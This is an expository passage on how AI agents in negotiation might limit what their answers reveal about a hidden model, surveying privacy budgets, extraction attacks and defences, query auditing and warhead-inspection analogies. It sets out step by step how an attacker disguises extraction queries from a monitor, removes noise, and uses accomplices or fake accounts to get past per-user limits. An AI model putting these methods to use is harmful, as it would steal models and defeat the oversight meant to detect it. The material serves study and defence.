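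The formulas for the advanced and optimal rules assume that both sides fix the number of answers and the noise in each one beforehand. In a negotiation, the asker may want to stop early, or the holder may want to answer an important question more accurately. Ryan Rogers, Aaron Roth, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan addressed this in 2016 with "privacy filters". A filter refuses any answer that would take the running total of leakage over an agreed limit. It has to account for the possibility that earlier answers influenced the choice of noise. Justin Whitehouse and co-authors showed in 2023 that filters can allow this flexibility with essentially the same bound on total leakage as the advanced rule.

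The refusal caps the total. A holder could avoid refusing by halving ε with every answer, starting at 0.5, which would keep the total below 1. But its tenth answer would be right only 50.02% of the time.

### What the noise costs an honest asker

A noisy answer at ε = 0.1 carries at most about 0.0018 bits, so an asker needs at least about 555 of them to learn one bit. A rival that wants to find a capitulation threshold with 1,024 possible values needs at least 5,550 noisy answers, while ten noiseless answers would be enough. A simple method is to ask each of the ten questions about 2,650 times and take the majority answer, which gives the exact threshold with 95% probability after about 26,500 answers.

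An honest asker has the same problem. If the holder wants to protect everything about its model, it counts any two models as neighbours, including one that keeps its agreements and one that breaks them. Every answer must then be almost equally likely from either model, but the asker wants to tell them apart. At ε = 0.1, it needs about 1,080 repetitions to be 95% confident in a single verdict, and under the basic rule those answers add up to a total ε of 108. One answer at ε = 2.94 would have given the same confidence.

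Noise also increases the number of answers a statistical audit needs. The regulator that needed about 1,540 clean answers to estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates would need more than 600,000 noisy verdicts at ε = 0.1, about 400 times as many. Someone training a copy of the model on the noisy verdicts would face an increase of the same order.

So if any two models count as neighbours, limiting the number of answers gives the holder most of what noise would, with less loss to the asker. A holder willing to reveal ten bits can give ten clean verdicts or about 5,550 noisy ones, and the asker would much rather have the ten clean ones. Noise does add deniability, because no single answer proves anything.

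Deniability also helps a dishonest holder, which can blame the noise for a false verdict. The two sides can prevent this by choosing the random error together. The holder commits to a secret random number, the asker then sends one of its own, and the two numbers combined determine whether the holder reverses the verdict. The holder can prove in zero knowledge that it followed the rule. The asker never sees the holder's number, so it can't undo the error.

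### Hiding one result at a time

The conflict eases if the holder protects something smaller than the whole model. Suppose the model has taken a test of 1,000 questions, and two sets of results count as neighbours if they differ on one question. Changing one result changes the number of correct answers by at most 1, so a little noise is enough to hide the change. The Laplace mechanism, the standard tool, adds noise whose typical size is the largest possible change, here 1, divided by ε. At ε = 0.1, the typical error is 10, and the reported score is within 30 of the true one 95% of the time.

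On a test of 1,000 questions, an error of 3 percentage points in the overall score may be acceptable. The same noise would amount to 0.3 points on a test of 10,000. Yet if an asker thought the model was equally likely to have answered a particular question right or wrong, seeing the score on the 1,000-question test can make it at most 52.5% sure of that result, even if it already knew the other 999.

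Defining neighbours narrowly also lowers the bound on total leakage from separate scores. Huang and colleagues restate a "parallel" composition rule, under which the total ε for answers about non-overlapping parts of a database is the largest ε of any one answer. If a score on the mathematics questions and a score on the coding questions each have ε = 0.1, their combined ε is also 0.1, because no single result affects both.

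Huang and colleagues show that an asker can use overlapping questions to get round a holder that reuses its stored noisy answer to a repeated question to limit privacy loss. Suppose the asker wants result 1 and already knows results 2 and 3. It asks how many of results 1 and 2 are right, then how many of results 1 and 3 are right, and subtracts what it knows. This gives it two separate noisy readings of result 1 without repeating a question. An asker that knows 12 other results can write 4,096 such questions, and at ε = 0.1 about 2,200 readings are enough to settle the hidden result with 95% confidence.

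The basic rule accounts for this leakage, although Huang and colleagues present it as leakage that differential privacy misses. Every one of those questions includes result 1, so each adds 0.1 to the total, which reaches about 220. The attack is a danger to holders that add to the total only when a question's wording repeats, or that treat overlapping questions as separate.

The protection also weakens as a secret affects more of the results. A habit that shows up in 200 of the 1,000 answers has a guarantee of 200 × 0.1 = 20, which is effectively no protection. No choice of neighbours hides a capitulation threshold from an asker whose questions are about that threshold. If thresholds a million apart count as neighbours, the noise hides differences of a few million, but an extortionist who knows the figure is around 10 million can still choose an effective threat.

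Developers often protect individual training records by limiting each record's influence on the model during training and adding noise, so that the finished model would have been almost as likely without that record. This protects the people in the data but does little to stop someone copying the model. *Marich* (2023) presents an attack that copies models by querying them with public data. It reports that copies of models trained in this way were only about 2.3% to 7.4% less accurate than a copy of the same model trained without the noise.

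### Paying mainly for failures

Dwork and co-authors found in 2009 that some long series of questions cost far less than the composition rules suggest. Their approach, now called the sparse vector technique, suits an asker that runs many checks and expects the model to pass nearly all of them. Suppose each check counts how many of 10,000 recorded episodes show some kind of misconduct, and the model fails if the count is above 500. The holder proceeds as follows:

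1. It adds noise to the limit of 500 once and keeps the noisy limit secret.
2. For each check, it adds fresh noise to the count and compares the result with the noisy limit.
3. It answers "pass" if the noisy count is below the noisy limit. At the first "fail" it stops, or it starts again with a new noisy limit and pays again.

The whole series of answers, up to and including the first "fail", leaks at most ε, however many passes come before it. Changing one episode moves each count by at most 1. If every count went up by 1, a noisy limit 1 higher would produce exactly the same passes, and that higher limit was almost as likely to be drawn. The single random number added to the limit therefore hides the changed episode in all the passes at once.

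With ε = 1 for the whole series, 100 checks are all correct with at least 95% probability if no count is within about 66 of the limit. For 10,000 checks, that margin rises only to about 103. If the holder instead reported 10,000 separate noisy counts on the same budget, the typical error in each would be 10,000 under the basic rule and about 540 under the advanced one.

With this technique, as with the count in bits, the leakage bound grows with the number of surprises, so a holder that expects to pass can agree to a very long list of checks. The method is easy to get wrong, however. Min Lyu, Dong Su and Ninghui Li showed in 2017 that several published versions didn't provide the privacy claimed for them.

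The technique doesn't help check a promise that a model must never break. The noise hides any one episode, so the answers are almost the same for a model that betrayed its partner once in 10,000 episodes as for one that never did.

### Noise meant to stop copying

Some researchers have tried to add noise only where a copier needs accurate answers. Attacks that see only labels depend on finding the decision boundary, while most ordinary queries fall well away from it. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019), short for "boundary differentially private layer", therefore reverses some answers near the boundary and leaves the rest unchanged.

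For each query, the layer checks whether the model's answer would change if any one input feature moved up or down by a set distance. If so, the query is in the sensitive zone and the layer applies randomised response. It stores the answer and returns it to anyone who repeats the query. The check can be slow, because a model with 113 features may need 226 extra runs for one query.

The privacy definition, which differs from the usual one, limits how well an adversary can tell whether two queries in the zone have the same true answer. At ε = 0.01, the setting Zheng and colleagues used most, the layer reverses about 46.5% of answers in the zone, as much noise as ordinary randomised response adds at ε = 0.14. The definition covers only two answers at a time, and bounds for two answers don't limit what thousands can reveal together. It therefore doesn't establish Zheng and colleagues' claim that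 an adversary can't locate the boundary within the zone however many queries it sends.

The edges of the noisy zone can also reveal its centre. Suppose a holder gives in to threats above 10 million and adds noise to every answer within 2 million of that figure. If a rival asks about many slightly different amounts, the answers will always be "no" below 8 million, always "yes" above 12 million, and mixed in between, so the rival can tell that the threshold is in the middle, at 10 million. An attacker could use the same method on any model whose boundary is straight.

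Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on a logistic regression model and a small neural network for each of two tasks, recognising poisonous mushrooms and predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. The defence lowered the copy's agreement with the original near the boundary by up to 12%. After 20,000 queries, users still received the model's true answer more than 80% of the time in three of the four cases. Widening the zone helped more than adding noise within it. The copies stopped improving within 20,000 queries, and usually before 5,000, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence of a permanent ceiling.

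The effect was smaller on image classifiers. In *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues tried the defence against an attack that queries a model with ordinary photographs. Agreement fell by 1.5% when the attacker chose photographs at random, and by 2.7% to 4% when it chose ones likely to be near the boundary. Few random photographs fall in the zone. Zheng and colleagues add that moving one feature at a time may be an unreliable way to find the boundary when there are thousands of features.

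An attacker can also remove noise by sending each query many times and averaging the answers. Li and colleagues do this, then copy a regression model by solving equations for its weights, as Tramèr and his co-authors did. They tested this attack on three logistic regression models protected by BDPL. The copies agreed with the originals 61% to 67% of the time after 1,000 queries and 88% after 20,000.

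BDPL, as originally described, returns the same stored answer to every exact repeat of a query, so averaging repeats would achieve nothing. The result therefore applies most directly when the holder draws new noise for each answer. Storing answers still protects the model only partially, because an attacker can change each query very slightly, as the rival does with its threats.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, make the more basic criticism that in BDPL's own experiments a copy agrees with the original close to 90% of the time once the attacker has made many queries. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, read the same experiments as heading towards about 80% agreement. On either reading, the copy ends up about as reliable as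 the noisy service.

Xian and colleagues explain why this might be expected. Suppose the holder answers by coin toss on 10% of inputs, so its users get wrong answers on 5% of inputs. A copier can't tell whether the true model's answer is yes or no on those inputs. If it has two equally plausible candidates that give opposite answers on all of them, it has to pick one at random. One candidate is right everywhere and the other is wrong on the full 10%, so the copier is also wrong on 5% of inputs on average.

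That balance depends on the copier having no reason to prefer one candidate. In one of Xian and colleagues' examples, the hidden model splits three-dimensional space with a flat surface, and the defence distorts its answers in a regular pattern. Users got the right answer 86% of the time, but a copy trained on those answers was right 92% of the time because the copier had fitted a flat surface through the errors. When the attacker's queries were less evenly spread, the defence worked better, and users got the right answer 98% of the time while the copy was right 90% of the time. But when Xian and colleagues optimised the queries for attacking a classifier of handwritten digits, the copy was nearly always more accurate than the service.

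*Marich* also tested adding noise to the answers themselves. The noise protected the hidden model at small values of ε but might not help much at larger ones. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), all such defences aim to add noise that badly degrades a copy while barely affecting legitimate users. Xian and colleagues' results suggest that this is hard to achieve when attackers and legitimate users send similar queries.

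Yan and colleagues' own defence adds more noise as an asker learns more. A monitor compares each query and answer with the model's training data to estimate how much of the information in that data the asker has obtained. The ε for the next answer falls as the estimate rises, slowly at first and then steeply, and reaches zero at a limit the holder sets. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, says the changing noise is harder for an attacker to predict and therefore harder to remove.

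In tests on logistic regression models and small neural networks, copies of models protected by BDPL, or by rounding the scores, stayed more than 80% accurate. The adaptive defence held the accuracy of copies to between 50% and 60% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing scores 50%. It also reduced the protected model's own accuracy to between about 84% and 96% after 20,000 queries, depending on the settings.

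The defence also relies on a monitor that can underestimate leakage. In a test on a spam filter, it estimated that an attacker had extracted 60.7% of the model when the true figure was 69.9%. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method slows the attack without eliminating it, and that it works less well on models with many inputs. An honest user who asks many questions would get worse answers in the same way, because the monitor measures how much a user has learned, not their intent.

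## How could two agents set a limit on questions and keep to it?

Adding noise to the answers hinders an honest asker about as much as a thief, so two agents that want to limit leakage will mostly have to limit how much the holder answers. The holder can always stop answering, but it is hard to choose a limit that leaves the asker with enough evidence to make a deal, and to refuse without revealing what the answer would have been.

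### Fixed lists and joint verdicts

The simplest arrangement is for both agents to sign a list of questions before the holder answers any of them. The asker then can't use one answer to choose the next question, so it can't pick threat sizes that halve the remaining range each time.

This protection weakens when the agents deal with each other repeatedly, because the asker can use the old answers to write each new list. Asking about three threat sizes divides the remaining range into four parts, so five yearly lists of three questions can find one value among 1,024, even though no list contains an adaptive question. Negotiating the list can also leak information. If the holder strikes out only the questions it would answer badly, the asker learns from the deletions.

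The agents can also combine the questions into one. Suppose the list has forty checks and the holder proves only whether its model passes all of them. The asker then learns at most one bit, instead of up to forty bits from separate verdicts. If the asker thinks the model has a 99% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, it should expect about a 67% chance that the model passes all forty. On average, the joint verdict then reveals about 0.92 bits, compared with 3.2 bits for the separate verdicts.

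Combining the checks into one answer reduces leakage only when the model fails at least one of them. A joint "yes" means that the model passed every check, so it reveals the same 0.58 bits as forty separate passes. After a joint "no", the asker knows only that at least one check failed, and its estimate that any particular check failed rises from 1% to about 3%. It can't tell whether the model betrays its partners or sometimes files a report late. An honest holder with one trivial fault therefore gets the same result as a treacherous one, and both may lose the deal.

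The agents can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which checks are essential and how many of the others the model may fail. If all forty were minor and the pass mark were 38, the model in the example would pass about 99% of the time, and the verdict would still be a single bit. But the holder has to refuse follow-up questions, because an asker that can respond to a "no" by requesting joint verdicts on smaller groups will find a failed check in at most six more questions.

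### Stopping before the asker knows too much

A simple count treats a harmless question and a dangerous one alike. The holder could instead estimate what the asker believes and stop answering before the asker becomes too sure of the secret. Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues describe this method in *Knowledge inference for optimizing and enforcing secure computations*. The holder starts with a guess at the asker's beliefs, for example that every value of the secret is equally likely, and sets a ceiling on the probability that the asker may assign to any one value. Before replying to a question, it calculates how each possible answer would change the asker's beliefs, and it refuses if any answer would push a probability above the ceiling. If it replies, it updates its estimate before the next question.

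In their example, the secret is a whole number from 0 to 9 and the question is whether it is at least 7. A "yes" leaves three candidates, so the asker would be one-third sure of each. A "no" leaves seven, at one-seventh each. Suppose the ceiling is one-fifth. A holder whose secret is 3 might think it safe to say "no", since one-seventh is below the ceiling, while a holder whose secret is 8 would have to refuse. But an asker that knows this rule can infer from the refusal that the secret is 7, 8 or 9, just as it could from a "yes".

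Mardziel and colleagues avoid the leak by having the holder refuse whenever at least one possible answer would exceed the ceiling, whatever the true secret is. The holder therefore refuses the question even when its secret is 3, so the asker learns nothing from the refusal.

Database researchers had already met the same problem. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example credited to Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers and must not let a user learn any of them. The user asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a refusal. If the largest were more than 5, the user couldn't tell which of the three it was, so the answer would be safe. The database would therefore refuse only if all three numbers were 5, so the refusal reveals them.

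In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing. An auditor, the program that decides whether to answer, is simulatable if someone who sees only the questions and the earlier answers can predict every refusal. An asker learns nothing from a refusal it could have predicted, just as a verifier in a zero-knowledge proof learns nothing from messages it could have written itself. In the example, a simulatable auditor always refuses to give the largest number after giving the sum, because the three numbers might be equal. The drawback is that it refuses even when the true answer would be harmless, as it nearly always is here.

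The rule sets a budget for questions about the capitulation threshold. Suppose the rival considers all 1,024 values equally likely and the holder sets the ceiling on any one value's probability at one in 64. The holder can answer four halving questions, which leave 64 candidates, and must then refuse every question that would narrow the range further. The rival learns at most 4 bits and is left with a window 64 million wide. A simulatable refusal also keeps the rival from reading a withheld proof as a "no", because the rival can see that the holder would have withheld it whatever the answer was.

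The weak point is the holder's first guess at what the asker believes. Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues (2012), in *Knowledge-Oriented Secure Multiparty Computation*, treat the source of this guess as outside their scope. They note that census data can supply it for personal details such as birthdays, but no census covers capitulation thresholds. Suppose a former partner has told the rival that the threshold is one of 32 values spread evenly over the range. The same four answers then leave two candidates instead of 64. The rival now has a 50% chance of guessing the exact figure, while the holder estimates that chance at under 2%.

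The ceiling can apply to any fact about the secret. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) describes a database whose owner lists the facts to protect from each user and, for each fact, a probability that the user's belief must stay below. A holder could use such a list to keep a rival from becoming 80% sure that the threshold is below 50 million, which may matter more than hiding the exact figure.

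Tracking an asker's beliefs exactly can take a lot of computing, so researchers use approximations. Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, represent the beliefs as probabilities attached to geometric regions. They found that using only simple shapes, such as intervals, made the checks much faster with little or no loss of precision. *ANOSY* (2022) tracks a set of values that is guaranteed to lie inside the set the asker still considers possible. If the smaller set is big enough to allow an answer, so is the real one, so errors in the approximation can only cause extra refusals. These methods suit secrets made up of a few numbers. A holder could use them to track a rival's beliefs about the holder's capitulation threshold, but could hardly use them to track beliefs about a trillion weights.

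### Questions that both sides must approve

Two negotiating agents may each have secrets, and some useful questions depend on both agents' secrets, such as whether one's reserve price is below the other's. Secure multiparty computation lets them compute the answer without showing each other their inputs. Mardziel and colleagues (2012) point out that nearly all earlier work on the technique took the question as given and studied only how to compute the answer. They add a step in which each party decides whether the question is safe to answer.

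An agent may need to know the other's secret to make that decision. Suppose A and B each hold a number from 1 to 10 and consider computing whether A's number is at most B's. If B's number is 5, either answer leaves B with five candidates for A's. If B's number is 1, B learns from a "yes" that A's number is also 1. As with proven statements, the danger also depends on what the agents have already computed, because two answers that are harmless separately can together reveal the number.

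Mardziel and colleagues describe two ways to decide whether to answer a question. In one, A considers every number that B might have and refuses if any of them would let B learn too much. A would always refuse the question in the example, since B's number might be 1. In the other, the joint computation, which already contains both numbers, checks whether the result would teach B too much. If so, B receives a rejection, while A may still receive the answer. B could have predicted the rejection from what it already knows, including its own number. This method allows more questions, but secure computation is already slow, and they leave an efficient version for future work. They also assume that all parties follow the protocol exactly, but rivals may not do so unless they have to prove it.

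### Charging for questions and watching for thieves

A company that sells answers to thousands of customers can't negotiate a list with each of them, but it can watch for customers who seem to be copying its model. In 2018 Manish Kesarwani and co-authors proposed an extraction warning, in which the provider trains a simple copy on each user's queries and answers, measures how much of the real model the copy has captured, and raises an alarm when the figure gets too high. Another detector, PRADA, looks for queries that are unusually close together, because several attacks make small changes to earlier inputs. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that PRADA doesn't catch attackers who use only natural data, such as ordinary photographs.

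Dziedzic and colleagues propose making suspicious users do extra computation instead of blocking them. Before a user can read an answer, the user's computer must solve a puzzle by finding a string that, when added to a given text, produces a hash starting with k zeros in binary. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work, but the provider can check the solution with a single hash.

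The provider sets k, and so the required work, by estimating how much the user has learned. It trains up to 250 models on parts of its data and has them vote on each query. If they agree, the answer depends little on any one part of the data, so the provider adds a small amount to the user's total, and if they disagree, it adds more. The provider then compares this total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries, and the required work rises exponentially with the difference.

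In a test on handwritten digits, the defence increased the time for an ordinary user's 10,000 queries from 74 seconds to 84. An attacker that sent unrelated photographs needed almost six hours, about 290 times as long as without the defence. But an attacker with 8,000 unlabelled digits of the right kind was barely slowed, from 59 seconds to 67, and its copy was 99.5% accurate, compared with 99.4% for the original.

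This defence would do little to deter a negotiating rival. Six hours of computing is a small burden when a threat worth millions is at stake, and ten yes-or-no questions about a threshold would hardly raise its estimate of leakage. That estimate tracks leakage about the training data, so it could miss a strategic secret entirely. The defence might even do more harm to an honest asker. The ordinary user in these tests sends typical inputs, but someone checking whether a model ever breaks its promises has to send untypical ones, and would have to do as much computing as an attacker.

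Fake accounts are another problem. Dziedzic and colleagues say that an attacker with many accounts must still solve a puzzle for each. But because the puzzle's difficulty rises exponentially with an account's excess, ten accounts with small excesses need far less computation than one with a large excess. To prevent this, they suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately, but leave testing that idea to future work.

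### Queries that a monitor can't recognise

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, show that for some models an attacker can disguise its queries completely. Their simplest case is the model from the property-testing example, which outputs whether the number of 1s at a secret set of positions is odd. The most revealing query is a string with a single 1, since the answer shows whether that position belongs to the set. A monitor would easily notice a series of such strings, so the attacker hides them:

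1. It submits many random strings and keeps the answers.
2. It secretly picks some of those strings and combines them with the revealing one, writing a 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1.
3. It flips a few positions at random and submits the result.
4. It combines the answer with the stored answers for the strings it picked. Their effects cancel, which leaves the answer to the revealing query.

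Sometimes the result is wrong because the flipped positions affected the answer, so the attacker repeats the procedure and takes the majority result. The monitor sees only strings that look random. It would have to solve the learning parity with noise problem to tell them from truly random ones, and cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve it.

Under a stronger version of that assumption, Canetti and Karchmer prove a similar result for decision trees of moderate size. The disguise works even if the monitor has extra information about the model, as the model's holder would. They note that earlier extraction attacks and monitors lacked rigorous guarantees. Karchmer later proved, under the same assumption, that no efficient monitor for models of this kind can both leave ordinary users alone and reliably catch extraction.

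The disguised queries in these results look like uniformly random inputs, so a service whose customers send photographs could still spot them. The proofs are for decision trees and may not carry over to large neural networks. In any case, a holder that counts answers doesn't need to recognise an attacker, because a disguised query uses up the allowance like any other.

Even when attackers disguise their queries imperfectly, a monitor must trade off missing attackers against accusing honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) derives upper limits on the share of attacks that a broad class of defences that track past queries can detect at a given false-alarm rate. The paper covers attacks that search for inputs that fool a model. Like hard-label extraction, these attacks often rely on long series of similar queries.

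### Pooled answers and new versions

A limit on each asker fails if the askers share their answers. Suppose the threshold is 470 million and the holder applies the one-in-64 ceiling to each rival separately. The first rival uses its four questions and learns that the threshold is between 448 and 511 million. Six accomplices then ask one question each, starting with "is it at least 480 million?", and halve the range until they have the exact figure. The holder allows these questions because no accomplice's single answer rules out much more than half of the 1,024 values. Even this group could not find the exact value of a threshold below 64 million, because the holder would refuse any question that might place it in a smaller range.

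The 2012 paper on joint computation assumes that parties neither collude nor communicate outside the computation, which two rivals cannot guarantee. The holder could apply one budget to all askers, but then a hostile outsider could use it up and leave an honest partner with no answers. The holder could accept questions only from identified parties, but the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported relied on fraudulent accounts, and an identified party can still pass on ten bits in a private message.

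A neutral body might keep the count. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the governance of machine learning, includes among the parties to a deployment a "trusted arbitrator" that audits services and settles disputes between the others. If every question about a holder's model went through one arbitrator, it could count them all against a single limit, and askers would gain nothing by pooling their answers. But the arbitrator would then have a full transcript of everyone's questions, so the holder would have to trust it more than it trusts any single rival.

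New versions of the model create a similar opening. If the holder starts a fresh record of the asker's beliefs with each version but keeps the old threshold, a rival can learn as much from six updates as from six accomplices. If it carries the old record forward, the allowance runs out and the asker has to trust later versions without checking them. A changed answer can also show the asker what the update altered. The holder could make old answers useless by changing the secret, for example by drawing a new threshold at random for each version, but it would then have to act on thresholds it wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

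### Secrets that show in conduct

Even a holder that never answers a question may reveal its secret by acting on it. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, with negotiations between nuclear powers in mind. In their model, two players repeat the same game many times, and whatever one wins the other loses. Only one player knows which of several payoff tables applies, but the other sees every move.

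A small example shows the dilemma. The informed player chooses top or bottom while its opponent chooses left or right. In table A, the informed player wins one point only if the choices are top and left. In table B, it wins one point only if they are bottom and right. The tables are equally likely. If the informed player uses its knowledge, it plays top in table A and bottom in table B, and wins half a point on average in the first round. But its move reveals the table, so the opponent can keep it from winning again. If it ignores its knowledge and flips a coin every round, it wins a quarter of a point per round on average. Over 100 rounds, it would average 25 points by ignoring its knowledge and half a point by using it.

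Aumann and Maschler worked out the best policy for any game of this kind. Let u(p) be what the informed player can guarantee per round if it ignores its knowledge, when the opponent gives table A a probability p. In the example, u(p) = p(1 − p). Over a long game, the most the informed player can average per round is given by the smallest concave function that is never below u, evaluated at p. (A concave curve never bends upwards.) Here u is already concave, so the informed player does best by hiding everything it knows.

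In other games, the curve has dips, and the informed player does better by leaking information on purpose. One of their examples starts with even odds between two tables. The informed player averages zero points per round if it hides everything or reveals everything, but it can average one point by choosing its moves so that the opponent ends up believing one table is three times as likely as the other.

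A rival can make the same kind of inference about a capitulation threshold. When the holder defies a threat of 8 million, the rival gets some evidence that the threshold is higher, and when the holder pays 12 million, the rival learns that the threshold is no higher than that. A rival that has run out of questions can make small real threats instead, at some loss to itself each time. The holder could hide its threshold by defying every threat, just as the informed player could hide its information by flipping a coin, but then it might as well have no threshold. A holder that gives in only to extreme threats reveals little because it seldom acts on the secret. Aumann and Maschler's formula applies only when one side's gain is the other's loss, but agents considering a merger also have interests in common, which may give them reasons to reveal more.

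### What warhead inspectors worked out

Arms control experts have designed verdict-only checks in detail. A treaty that limits warheads may need an inspector to confirm that an object is a real warhead while its owner keeps the design secret. From the 1990s, American, Russian and international experts worked on "information barriers", sealed units that measure an object's radiation and show only a green or a red light. The light might give a joint verdict on a fixed list of questions, turning green if the object contains plutonium, the plutonium is weapons grade, and its mass is above an agreed amount.

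The owner may worry that the unit stores or transmits the measurements, and the inspector may worry that a hidden switch turns the light green. The inspector can't take the unit apart after a measurement, because it may still contain the secret.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in 2014 that the machine should never contain the secret. In their design, neutrons pass through the object and strike an array of detectors, whose counts form an image of its interior. Before the test, the owner secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same agreed total. If the total is 5,000 and a warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through to one detector and 3,000 to another, the owner preloads them with 3,800 and 2,000. The inspector then reads about 5,000 on both, with random variation that doesn't depend on the warhead's design. The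 inspector could have predicted those readings, so it learns only that the object matches.

A dishonest owner might preload the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead, which it might have picked at random from a deployed missile, and randomly assigns the sets of preloaded detectors to the two objects. A set that suits the fake won't suit the reference, so an owner that prepares one set for each has a one-in-two chance of passing one test and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten.

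As with a model's verdicts, a failure leaks more than a pass, because if the object doesn't match the reference, the readings show where and by how much they differ. The owner's secrecy is therefore certain only if it presents genuine warheads. In 2016 members of the group demonstrated the method on small steel and aluminium cubes, which falls far short of a test on a warhead.

Two agents could borrow from this design by fixing the test in advance, letting the asker make the random choices, and building the check so that the asker could have predicted every reading from an honest holder. Zero-knowledge proofs already do much of this in software, with a commitment in place of the preloaded detectors. Sealed hardware for inspecting models would raise the same mutual distrust as the information barrier.

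Comparison with a reference is harder to apply to hidden models. Warheads of one type are nearly identical, so the inspector needs only one genuine example and can ask the same question at every inspection. A hidden model usually has no trusted counterpart. Once an asker has accepted a model, the holder can prove that it is still running the same one while revealing little about it, but each new agreement may raise a question that no earlier check covered.
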